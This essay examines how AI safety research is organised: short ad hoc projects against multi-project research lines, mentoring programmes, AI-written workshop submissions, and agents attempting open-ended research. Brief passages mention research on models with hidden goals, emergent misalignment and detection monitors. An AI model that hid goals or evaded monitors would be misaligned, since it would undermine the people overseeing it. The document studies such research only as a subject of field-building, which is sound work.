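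He blames recruitment for much of this. He argues that student clubs in the effective altruism movement have brought in fairly typical science undergraduates, but seeing how to approach the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He wants the field to recruit people at the postdoc level and let them form a mostly separate community. His example of a healthier community is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

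One of ILIAD's organisers replied that the praise was flattering but the dismissal of everyone else was unfair. The organiser called sparse autoencoders exciting, and research on debate and delegated oversight vitally important. Alarming demonstrations of AI misbehaviour might not be deep science, but they probably influence policy far more than a long conceptual essay. The organiser also believes theoretical work is neglected and could be crucial, and worries that contempt for the mainstream makes it harder to win support for theory. The organiser also quoted a colleague who made perhaps the best point against Wentworth, that turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways to find out whether you are fooling yourself.

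Other critics questioned the diagnosis. One later reviewer of the postmortem wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS trainees, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems people can solve. The reviewer also argued that Wentworth was holding alignment to a very high standard, repeating a point from the original discussion that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer accepted much of the diagnosis but thought that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

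A theorist replied to the ILIAD organiser that even if mainstream work is valuable, it now has many more people than theory does, so an additional researcher adds more to theory. Someone can accept this without believing Bob is wasting his time.

The main disagreement is about whether work on the easier problems ever leads to progress on the hard ones. Wentworth concedes that, on his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. A research line could provide some evidence. Bob's toy results were worth having if the fifth project on debate can handle a difficulty that the first could not, but if it has only handled more toy problems, Wentworth looks right about debate.

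Most of Wentworth's criticism is about which questions people choose. If Bob spent ten years on a research line about debate, with excellent handovers, Wentworth would presumably think the ten years wasted. But the selection he describes also depends on how often someone checks for results, which is a matter of organisation. In an invented example, a researcher on a hard problem has a 20% chance of producing something visible in any three months, and a researcher on an easy problem has an 80% chance. Equal numbers start on each, and funders drop anyone who has produced nothing visible since the last review.

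| Reviews | Hard-problem researchers left after a year | Easy-problem researchers left after a year | Share of those left who work on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 0.16% | 41% | 0.4% |
| Once a year | 59% | 99.8% | 37% |

When funders decide after each three-month project whether its results justify another, they drop nearly everyone working on hard problems. A funder who commits to a year keeps over half of them. A research line helps only if the commitment covers several projects, because researchers who must justify the line at every handover face the same problem as Alice. However, 41% of hard-problem researchers have nothing to show after a full year of work, and some of them, like Alice, would have done better to leave in the spring.

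### A workshop, a course and a hackathon

Nobody has measured what share of AI safety research is shallow, but a few recent cases show how quickly the number of papers is growing.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its chairs know the subject well, but in 2026 they often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what the paper contributed. They ran every submission and review from all three meetings through Pangram, software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram scored each paper in chunks, and the chairs calculated the share that scored above a set threshold.

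AI-written text had become more common in the workshop's submissions. Rejected papers were the most heavily flagged, while over 90% of spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six papers. Both single-author papers and papers by people with several first authorships contained more AI-written text than average.

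Reviewers were using AI too. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of reviews in full. For 24 heavily AI-written papers, the chairs could compare a clearly human review with a clearly AI one, and the AI's rating was 1.38 points higher on average. If that pattern holds more widely, peer review may be getting worse at filtering out weak papers while the number of weak papers is growing.

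This analysis measures how people write, not how good their research is. Someone with a deep result and poor English might have an AI draft the whole paper. The rejections don't prove the research was shallow either, since reviewers who dislike AI prose may have marked papers down for it. Pangram's makers also donated the computing credits for the analysis. The chairs didn't try to separate the effect of AI tools from the field's ordinary growth, and they didn't record which papers came from training programmes. However, the rise in single-author papers suggests that many of the extra papers came from people working outside any supervised team.

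Algoverse, a company that mentors high-school and college students in AI research, is closer to the ad hoc form. Its founder, Kevin Zhu, said he had published 113 AI papers in a year, many with his students as co-authors, and 89 of them were to appear at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The Guardian broke the story, and Frank Landymore covered it for Futurism in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*. Students pay $3,325 for a twelve-week online course and are expected to submit work to a conference. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them all. Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that his teams had written the papers with AI. He said they used standard tools such as reference managers and spellcheckers, and sometimes language models to edit or clarify the text.

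The total alone doesn't show that any one paper is bad. If Zhu worked forty hours a week for fifty weeks on nothing but these papers, he could spend about eighteen hours on each. A MATS mentor in winter 2023–24 typically spent 20 to 30 hours communicating with each trainee. Eighteen hours might be enough for light supervision, but hardly for an author's share of the work on every paper. The course is a very clear example of deadline pressure, since paying students have twelve weeks to produce something they can submit.

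Apart's Global South hackathon in 2026 gave teams only 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. Teams submitted 216 reports, and Apart gave prizes or honourable mentions to 13, or 6%. It divided the prizes by region, so a prize is weak evidence of how a report would compare with other research. Gelves (2026), who organised the Bogotá hub, writes in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that most of the 25 people who submitted a report there had never done AI safety research before. One of the hub's two winning teams built an open dataset of attacks that armed groups in Colombia carried out with modified commercial drones. Other researchers may be able to use the data even if the accompanying analysis is brief, so the dataset is a good candidate for a small but useful result.

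Follow-up matters more than the reports, and the only figures on it come from Bogotá. Nine of the 16 participants there who answered Apart's survey were continuing their project or had started related work, and five more planned to when they had the resources. People who answer such a survey are probably keener than those who don't. When Gelves wrote, Apart had not yet chosen which teams to take further. Gelves thought the main obstacle was organisers' time, because people wanted to keep working but a part-time volunteer couldn't support them. If so, some of these reports may stay shallow because nobody was available to help with a second month of work.

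### When agents do the engineering

A finished paper is no longer reasonable evidence that somebody spent months on a question, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show why in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own language-model use, and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

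The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing almost impossible to follow.

Both agents had enough time. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Their first hypotheses were ambitious and much like the human researchers', but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them. One grader noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less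 interesting" each time.

A deadline both limits a team's time and requires it to hand something in. The agents had plenty of time but still had to deliver a paper, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this requirement may have pushed the agent working on tabular data to write up a negative result. After a few signals failed, it concluded that no such signal could work, which one grader called "a huge leap". If trainees behave similarly, a longer programme won't help much unless they are also allowed to finish without a paper. But trainees, unlike the agents, have careers and mentors, and the agents may just have had poor judgement. Kirgis and his co-authors disagree about the cause.

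The agents also received plenty of criticism from an AI reviewer, which read their drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made each draft more honest but no more interesting.

A few minor findings in the papers interested the graders. For example, the agent working on personas trained a model only on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. A later team could follow up on this result even though the paper failed.

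Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The researchers did repeat the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it found a more realistic dataset. Anthropic's automated researchers, by contrast, did well on problems where a benchmark scored every attempt. Agents of this generation can therefore easily run a new variation on an existing set-up, but they struggle to decide whether it is worth running. This makes research lines more prone to low-effort variations than they were when each one took a person several weeks.

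### Why crowded fields change slowly

Even a deep paper has little effect if nobody notices it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most-cited papers change more slowly in subjects that publish more. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in subjects publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those publishing 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new papers that disrupted earlier work more than they built on it fell from 49% to 13%, measured by the same kind of citation score that Wu and colleagues used.

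Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to famous papers, so authors stay close to those papers. New ideas also arrive so fast that they crowd one another out before any can spread. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest subjects it took less than a year. That is too quick for people to have gradually discovered the paper through other papers' references, so a good idea in these subjects may never get attention if it doesn't get it at once.

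The pattern doesn't prove that the growing number of papers causes the stagnation. Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's *Supplementary Information* that a young subject may explore widely until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which may then attract more people. They still found an effect of size after allowing for the passage of time, but could not rule out other causes. It is also unclear how large a field AI safety is for this purpose. Arb Research's survey for 2025 had around 800 links, which puts the field near the small end. But AI safety papers also compete for readers at conferences like NeurIPS, which received more than 21,500 submissions in the year of the Algoverse story.

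If the pattern does apply, research lines have an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of any single paper. Three or four papers that develop one new idea can keep it in front of busy readers long enough for them to absorb it, while an ad hoc paper has only one chance to reach them. But a line that publishes many near-identical papers makes it harder for other researchers' work to be noticed.

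### Does growth dilute the field?

Some people in AI safety would prefer fewer researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement because it would lower the field's quality, and says he doesn't really understand this concern. He argues that if outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and, as a last resort, funders can slow growth by giving less money. He would expect a larger field to do more good overall even if the average researcher got worse.

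A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, replied that selection can't protect the field in this way. People whom the field turns away may feel that it owes them something. They learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and some organise to lower the standards. The commenter compared this to elite universities, where people who would not have been there in earlier decades push for relaxed admissions and inflated grades. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years.

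Kidd mainly cites MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Among applicants who completed every stage of the 2025 application, the rate was about 7%. The commenter replied that a falling rate is what one would expect if the argument were right, because applicants put more effort into looking good when a programme is harder to get into.

The falling acceptance rates are compatible with either view. Suppose a selection test passes 80% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones. If 100 of 300 applicants are strong, the programme accepts 90 people, or 30% of applicants, and 89% of those accepted are strong. If the pool grows to 4,000 and only 200 are strong, the programme accepts 350 people, or 9%, and fewer than half of them are strong. The cohort is weaker even though the acceptance rate is much lower. A programme with a better test could report the same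 fall in its acceptance rate while its cohorts became stronger.

Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts said the eighth had fewer really impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones. One guess in the discussion was that early cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that this supply had since shrunk. Kidd suggested tracking the graduates of different programmes over time, which would be much better evidence than acceptance rates. He would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less research impact than the average MATS participant, partly because SPAR admits about three times as many people, but he acknowledged that other differences between the programmes could confound the comparison.

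Selecting trainees better would only partly solve the problem of shallow output. An excellent trainee with a twelve-week deadline still has good reason to choose a question they can answer quickly, and may be especially good at finding one. Several mentors want trainees who can run experiments well and expect them to learn judgement on the job, so a test that suits those mentors won't necessarily identify people who choose deeper questions.

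### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to limit how many papers a person may submit. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal whose single-author submissions had increased thirteenfold in a year, is introducing an annual budget for each author. Each submission uses part of every author's budget, and the more authors a paper has, the less it uses of each one's. A person can submit two papers a year if they always write alone, or nine if all their papers have nine authors. The journal doubles the budget for its active reviewers and editors.

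This limit on papers would not affect a trainee with one paper, but a mentor who coauthors papers with a dozen small teams could exceed it. It also rewards people for adding names to a paper. Chu and Evans warn that if other academic rewards stay the same, a limit may lead researchers to drop their novel ideas and submit the safe ones.

The chairs of the interpretability workshop proposed that conferences publish rejected submissions with their authors' names, as ICLR, another large AI conference, already does. This might deter people from submitting papers they haven't read, but it might also deter newcomers with unusual ideas, since a public rejection harms a beginner more than it harms someone with twenty good papers.

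Programmes can act earlier by reviewing a project before anyone writes it up. Two experienced reviewers could ask the team what result it expects and who would act differently if that result were true. They need to ask while the team still has time to change the question, and have the authority to stop the project. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received plenty of sound criticism, but only after they had drafts to defend. If both reviewers spent two hours on each project, reviewing a round the size of SPAR's, with 137 projects, would take 548 hours, about as much mentor time as a dozen ad hoc projects in the earlier worked example. Senior reviewers may also prefer questions like the ones that established their own reputations.

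A programme could also let trainees finish with a short account of why they couldn't solve the problem. Alice would then have something to show for her three months, and the next person to work on eliciting latent knowledge could start from her notes. Funders would need someone knowledgeable to read these accounts, because a vague one might come from someone who had thought hard about a very difficult problem or from someone who had done almost nothing.

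On a research line, the most direct remedy is to publish variations together. Domingues and colleagues reported all 104 of their fine-tuned models in one paper, though a less restrained group could have split them into a dozen. Readers can compare the variations in one table and more easily see which ones made a difference. But a bundled paper takes longer and has room for only one or two first authors, which hurts trainees who need a first-author paper to get their next job.

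## What newcomers learn under each form

Shallow papers would matter less if the people who wrote them became good researchers. Many programmes exist mainly to train people, so a weak first paper may be acceptable.

On a research line, a newcomer gets a working method, a clear first task and colleagues who already know the problem. In the invented monitoring line, someone on the second team could spend the first week rerunning the monitor on the first team's tasks. If the detection rate matches the first team's figure, the newcomer's set-up works. If not, they know straight away that something is wrong and can ask the people who built the monitor. A trainee who builds everything from scratch may take two months to discover that an early mistake has ruined the data.

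The argument for training newcomers on ad hoc projects is that they make the main choices themselves. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, and people presumably develop it by making choices and seeing how they turn out. By the fourth project in a research line, others have already made the biggest choices. A trainee who joins a line on monitoring at that point could become very good at running experiments without ever having to ask whether monitoring is worth studying.

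### Who chooses the question?

In many ad hoc projects, the mentor chooses the question too, so newcomers under rules like SPAR's or LASR's get little practice in choosing one. Trainees have much more freedom at GovAI and in Apart's hackathons.

A research line can also leave trainees some choice. If the last team left six open problems, the next team can pick one and defend the choice to people who know why the other five are hard. In any project, trainees can decide what to try next and when to give up on an approach, if the mentor lets them.

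Newcomers also need to find out whether they chose good research questions. This is difficult in a short project because it may take a year or more to tell whether a question was worth asking, and by then the trainee has left. A research line has a record of earlier choices. A mentor could show a trainee the experiments that previous teams considered, without the results, and ask which ones the trainee would have run and what they would expect to find. The trainee could then check a dozen judgements in an afternoon. This is a suggestion rather than an established method, and it would work only if the earlier teams had written down their failures.

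Dovetail, a small group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals), let its trainees choose. Its leader paid four fellows $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant. Together they worked roughly 1,000 hours over about three months, or about six full-time weeks each. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They published no papers because the leader thought they did not yet have results worth a paper.

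The leader let all four fellows work on whatever interested them most, and they ended up with four different projects. As a result, they collaborated less, and the leader struggled to follow all the work and was less useful to them. Looking back, the leader thought some would have been just as happy with a different project, so more of them could have worked together.

The fellows spent most of their time learning the subject, as had the participants in a project the leader ran earlier at AI Safety Camp. The leader concluded that it takes about three months to get people up to speed. The fellowship had gone well enough for the leader to extend it by several months with the same people, who were then much more likely to produce results.

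Four fellows are too few to establish much, and the leader partly blamed a lack of skill at getting results quickly. The explanations were also a deliberate choice, since trying to explain something often shows people what they haven't understood. But the three-month format seems to suit experimental work better than theory. In an experimental project, a newcomer can often train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a paper even if the result is disappointing. If learning the subject takes the whole three months and the programme offers no second project, newcomers leave just as they become useful.

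### What employers want

MATS divides AI safety researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and develop existing research agendas. Connectors create new agendas, often by linking theory with experiments. Amplifiers manage people and projects and help other researchers get more done. The categories are rough, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

In interviews MATS Research conducted in late 2025, employers mostly wanted Iterators for technical research. However, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. They were also looking for more Amplifiers.

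A research line is good preparation for an Iterator's job. New employees usually have to understand someone else's code and produce results on a question they didn't choose, as a trainee does when joining a line. Interviewees complained that candidates had trouble navigating large codebases, and suggested that programmes give fellows a shared one to work on. A line's code is much smaller than an AI company's, but a trainee still has to read it and change it without breaking a colleague's experiment. An ad hoc project that starts with no existing code offers less practice at this.

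Amplifiers also have more to do on a research line than in a one-off project with two or three people, where there is little to manage. On a research line, someone has to organise the handovers, look after the shared code and help the next team get started. A trainee who stays for a second project could take on some of that work.

It is less clear how to train a Connector, someone who develops new research agendas. Such people tend to have read widely and argued with other researchers for years. In an ad hoc project, trainees get little practice in setting an agenda unless they choose the question themselves, and even then they may not have enough time to learn why earlier ideas failed. A research line gives them time to understand one problem deeply and perhaps see what is wrong with the usual approach, but they may have to leave the line to try another.

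Running many experiments can also develop taste. MATS expects that Iterators with enough experience will often do well in jobs meant for Connectors. This is another reason to let newcomers start with a working set-up, where they can make more predictions and see more of them fail. But a programme should not assume that everyone who runs enough experiments will learn to choose good ones.

Employers' forecasts about Connectors are uncertain. A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's 2024 interviews, since it would be bad to train people for jobs that never appear. Someone involved in the new study replied that MATS had not formally assessed them, though the three types seemed to have held up. Employers may also be the wrong people to ask, because many organisations begin with one Connector whose ideas everyone else develops, and may have no vacancy for another. A reader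 of the 2024 interviews compared asking them to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS Research also suggests that training people to set agendas may help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones.

The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues fit the employers' forecast reasonably well, since their agents did all the engineering but chose poor data and experiments. The two years end in late 2027, and someone who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes the extension will be looking for a job around then or soon after. Programmes should therefore be careful about training people only to carry out a mentor's plan, whether for one project or a sequence.

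### How long does it take to judge a researcher?

Employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some wanted to assess candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others suggested a four-week work trial instead, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research.

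These proposals suit different needs. A month may be enough for an employer to learn whether someone writes good code and gets on with the team. To learn whether the person can choose a sensible next step after a disappointing result, the employer has to wait until one occurs and see what the person does without help.

The amount of supervision may matter more than the length of the project. In an invented example, 30% of trainees can work independently. Under close supervision, 80% of them and 70% of the others complete a good project. Under light supervision, those rates fall to 70% and 25%.

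| Evidence about a trainee | Chance that the trainee can work independently |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One good project under close supervision | 33% |
| Two good projects under close supervision | 36% |
| One good project under close supervision, then one under light supervision | 58% |

A second closely supervised project adds very little information about the trainee, because the mentor's good decisions hide the trainee's bad ones. A second project with less help adds much more. In the example, success on one project doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. That is unrealistic because people learn, but the difference between the last two rows would probably remain.

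A research line makes it easier to test how well a trainee works with less supervision. By the second project, the trainee already knows the code and the background, so the mentor can give less help without leaving them stuck. If the project then fails, poor judgement is a more likely explanation than unfamiliar software. A programme could also run this test with two unrelated projects, but a failure on the second would be harder to interpret. The MATS extension is long enough for either arrangement, but the test only works if mentors reduce their supervision.

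Four-week trials are also easier to run on a research line. A candidate could start with working code and a task that takes a few weeks, and the employer could compare several candidates on similar tasks. In a new ad hoc project, set-up might take most of the month. But the employer learns less about how a candidate chooses questions when the task is better prepared, so such trials would probably identify Iterators well and Connectors poorly.

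Interviewees suggested an easier improvement that suits either form, a standard evaluation in which mentors rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers give much more weight to assessments from AI safety researchers they know than to ordinary academic references, which tend to describe every student as brilliant. The evaluation would be more useful if it also recorded who chose the question and how much help the trainee had, because a mentor who made every important decision has little basis for rating the trainee's taste.

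### The Freshman Research Initiative

The closest controlled evidence on research lines as training comes from first-year students at the University of Texas at Austin. The professor who planned the Freshman Research Initiative had many older students asking to work in his laboratory. Teaching them the basics took a year, and they then graduated before they had time for meaningful science, according to The Alcalde's *Research Program Boosts Student Retention Dramatically*. Dovetail had much the same problem on a shorter timescale. The university responded by starting students earlier and keeping them longer.

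UT Austin's Freshman Research Initiative had 43 students in spring 2006 and now takes about 1,100 new students a year, while another 700 stay on as peer mentors, according to the university's *For 20 Years a UT Initiative Has Put First-Year Students* (2026). The Daily Texan's *Freshman Research Initiative helps freshmen pursue lab experience* (2018) reports that students rank their five favourite research streams and the programme assigns them to one. A stream has about 35 students. A research educator, who is a scientist with a doctorate, helps run it, and older students who have already taken part help the newcomers, according to UT Austin's *The Freshman Research Initiative (FRI) Program*.

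A professor leads each stream, and the professor's own research guides it, according to SERC's *Freshman Research Initiative, The University of Texas at Austin*, a profile on a science-education website. Students don't choose the stream's overall direction. A stream may cover more than one question, so it isn't necessarily a research line. But its students share methods and equipment, and the staff and peer mentors can pass on what they learned from one year to the next.

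In *Early Engagement in Course-Based Research Increases Graduation Rates*, Rodenbusch, Hernandez and colleagues (2016) compared 2,449 participants with the same number of non-participants. They used information such as test scores, school courses, sex, race, family income and parents' education to estimate how likely each student was to join, then paired participants with non-participants who had been about equally likely to join. After matching, the two groups were almost identical on these measures.

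The programme consisted of three courses over three semesters, and not everyone finished. The table gives each group's odds relative to those of students who never joined. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The ranges in brackets are 98.3% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Courses completed | Relative odds of a science or technology degree | Relative odds of graduating within six years |
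|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.69 (0.41–1.16) | 0.63 (0.36–1.10) |
| First and second | 1.37 (0.92–2.04) | 1.07 (0.64–1.78) |
| All three | 6.08 (3.65–10.12) | 2.43 (1.34–4.43) |

Only the students who completed all three courses did clearly better. Of those who graduated, an estimated 94% earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 71% of the matched students who graduated. An estimated 83% of the students who completed all three courses graduated within six years in any subject, compared with 66% of the matched students.

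These results could mean that research experience helps only if it lasts more than a year, which would favour longer projects and research lines. They could also mean that students who were going to succeed anyway were more likely to finish the programme. Carleton University's *Keeping Students in STEM*, a biologist's commentary, notes that the study was not a randomised experiment and may still have some selection bias.

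The comparison also has a timing problem. Anyone who completed the third course had stayed at the university for three semesters, but Rodenbusch and colleagues matched students on their characteristics at arrival, so the comparison group could include people who left in their first year. Suppose the programme had no effect, 20 out of every 100 students left within three semesters, and 66 of the remaining 80 graduated. The graduation rate would be 66% in the comparison group and 83% among those who completed the programme, the same as the real figures. A selective university probably loses fewer students that early, so some of the effect may be real. Comparing everyone who joined the programme, including those who left after one course, with everyone who didn't join would largely avoid this problem.

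The matching also left out how much each student wanted to become a scientist. *Broadening participation*, a 20-year follow-up of two other American training programmes, matched students on their intention to become research scientists as well as on background and grades. Matching on intention is especially important for AI safety programmes, because many of their applicants are already keen to enter the field.

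Even without flaws, the Texas study would not compare research lines with ad hoc projects, because most of the matched students had an ordinary university education rather than a one-off research project with a mentor. The programme also combined a shared research direction with a specialist teacher, older students who could answer questions and a ready-made group of friends, any of which might have kept people at university.

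Graduation rates are also weak evidence of whether a programme produces independent researchers, because a student can graduate by passing courses that other people designed, without ever choosing a research question. Most AI safety trainees are older, and many already have degrees. *A Research Preparatory Program for First-Year College Students* (Baiduc, Drane and colleagues, 2016), a study of another first-year research programme, found that participants did more research than matched students but pursued science degrees at the same rate.

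Other studies of undergraduate research don't fill this gap. Linn, Palmer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Undergraduate research experiences* and found that most students rated their research experience highly, but that nobody had documented specific benefits. More recently, Redfield and colleagues (2024) matched computing students at two universities more rigorously, but measured grades and whether students stayed in computing.

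The Texas programme is more useful as an example of how to organise training. Each stream has a permanent teacher, whereas most AI safety mentors supervise alongside another job. Students who continue through the summer get more independence and responsibility. Binghamton University's *Course Sequence* describes a similar programme, in which students write a research proposal in the second semester and carry out a team project in the third. An AI safety programme could give trainees a similar progression on a research line. They might repeat an earlier experiment in their first month, extend it over the following two, and then propose the next project themselves.

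Such work can also give students a sense of ownership. *Building Authentic Science Experiences*, a study of research courses taken in sequence, cites earlier studies in which research courses had this effect. Ownership may keep students motivated, but they can have it without learning to judge whether a project is worth doing.

### What happens to AI safety trainees

The evidence on AI safety trainees is much thinner. One person compiled a dataset of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Apart's, mostly by going through their profiles by hand. Of these, 72 (11%) did another fellowship afterwards, and 80 (12%) had already done one.

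The compiler thought it didn't seem very efficient for over a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship. A commenter thought it was plausibly fine. If a fellowship is a way to pay for a career change and provide a mentor, some people will need three months, others will need six, and some will change careers later or never.

Much depends on what people did in the second fellowship. Those who continued the same work effectively had a longer project with another application in the middle, while those who started on an unrelated question may have gained breadth or may just have been waiting for a job. The published figures don't distinguish these cases, but a researcher with access to the dataset could compare the 72 people's first and second projects.

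Overall, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% at MATS and 20% at ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge. MATS tends to take more experienced people, and its long extension may give them the extra time that others get from a second programme. The overall figure will rise as current participants and recent graduates have time to do another fellowship.

The compiler also made a quick estimate of how many alumni were still working in AI safety, using AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted. A high proportion would be hard to interpret even if it were accurate, because people apply to these fellowships wanting to work in the field, and the programmes choose the applicants who seem most likely to succeed. MATS selects people who are already close to being able to contribute, since ten weeks is too short to train most people from scratch. Nobody knows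 how many alumni would have found similar work without a fellowship.

University groups have similar difficulties. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by organisers at the University of British Columbia, reports that more than 50 people took part in the group's programmes in its first academic year. The organisers were unsure how much the programmes affected participants' careers, though they guessed from limited evidence that the effect was significant but not huge.

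Organisers disagree about what these students most need. In the discussion of *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, by Yixiong, Parv and other organisers at Georgia Tech, a University of Chicago organiser argued for giving very junior students their first research experience. The organiser thought this could save them about a year, although they would probably still need at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. A Georgia Tech organiser replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with the group had never been exposed to technical research. This organiser thought a first publication in AI safety would help them most and could greatly shorten the time before they got a full-time job.

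Ad hoc projects have an advantage for trainees who most want a first publication, because each project can give a trainee a separate paper. A trainee on a research line may get a result faster by using existing code, but might have to share the paper with many other authors.

A publication may help people get jobs without making them better researchers. Employers told MATS Research that having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has, is more informative than a publication. Perhaps a paper mainly helps a student get into a selective programme, where they can meet a mentor who will later recommend them. If so, a student who doesn't yet have a mentor like that has good reason to want a paper quickly, while a MATS fellow might gain more from a second project with the same mentor.

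Mentors are hard to find at this stage too. Georgia Tech's group had no professors actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR quickly filled up. The group began pairing faculty mentors with experienced student organisers acting as research managers. Over 30 students answered its call for researchers in April 2025, and it had six projects under way that summer. The Chicago group had used organisers in the same way, with only a small commitment from outside mentors, and considered it successful. Experienced students could also maintain a research line if they stayed at the university for several years, much like the peer mentors in Texas.

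A programme could test the training argument much more directly. Trainees who would accept either form could agree to let a lottery decide whether they joined a research line or started a new project. A year later, each trainee could write a research proposal without help, and reviewers who didn't know the trainee's group could score it. The lottery would remove most of the self-selection problem, and the scores would be a closer measure of research taste than job titles are. With 30 trainees in each group, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so several programmes would probably have to run it together.

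## When to start, continue or stop a research line

A group can move between ad hoc projects and research lines. It can try several questions in short projects, commit to one that yields results, and return to short projects when there is little left to learn from it. Whenever a project ends, someone has to decide again whether to continue. At SPAR, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp, that decision mostly falls to whichever mentor or project lead wants to carry on, and nobody has to give reasons for stopping or continuing.

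### What justifies a start

A research line is worth starting when a result has survived a check, several questions follow from it, and a mentor intends to stay.

The check matters because all later work depends on the result, and in the earlier invented example nearly half of the unchecked positive findings were false. A good check tests for the most likely fault, such as a quirk of the dataset, and may take only a couple of weeks. Turner and Soligo began their work on emergent misalignment by reproducing it with different training data.

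Before starting a research line from a project, someone should be able to sketch three further projects in which the result of one would change the plan for the next. If the only follow-ups anyone can think of repeat the work with another model or dataset, the original team can probably do them all in the same paper.

A research line takes more of a mentor's time at first than separate projects do, so the mentor needs to stay until it starts saving time. In the worked example on mentors' time, the line began to save hours at the third project, or at the fifth if upkeep is counted. With three-month projects, that is nine to fifteen months. A mentor who expects to change jobs in the summer should find a successor before starting a line, or run a single project instead.

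Until these conditions hold, short projects let researchers explore with less time and effort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how the team limits this stage. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. For example, one group hides a goal in a model and another tries to find it. If the researchers can't think of a suitable task, they move on.

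Two weeks is very little time for theoretical work. Dovetail's fellows needed about three months to learn their subject, so a two-week limit would have ended all four of their projects before they had done so. The DeepMind team is sceptical of long-term bets without milestones and wants its work to be useful within about ten years. Someone who thinks the important problems are theoretical will want a longer trial, but should still decide in advance when it ends.

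### How soon should a beginner give up?

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gives newcomers similar advice in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). They should spend at most a month on the basics and two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they should move on to something else unless the project seems truly promising.

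Nanda's main reason is that beginners learn fastest from quick feedback. He also warns that they tend to become convinced of an idea before they can recognise a bad one, and then can't bear to drop it. He thinks one of the most useful things a mentor can do is press them to change direction.

An independent researcher whose first AI security paper was accepted at a workshop in 2026 objects to this advice. The researcher used to switch projects whenever they became difficult, and blames that habit for a lack of substantial contributions. The researcher argues that people learn why a problem is hard by failing at it, and need to stay with it long enough to use what they learned. The recommendation is to choose one narrow problem and spend weeks or months reading, reimplementing and extending the work on it.

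Nanda and the independent researcher are partly talking about different stages. Nanda is writing for someone who has been doing research for a month or two and mainly wants to learn. The independent researcher had already tried several projects and wanted to get one through peer review. Nanda might well have approved of how the successful paper proceeded. It began with two weeks of finding out whether the idea was possible, before four months of building and experiments and another four of writing. Nanda also tells people to continue when a project is going well.

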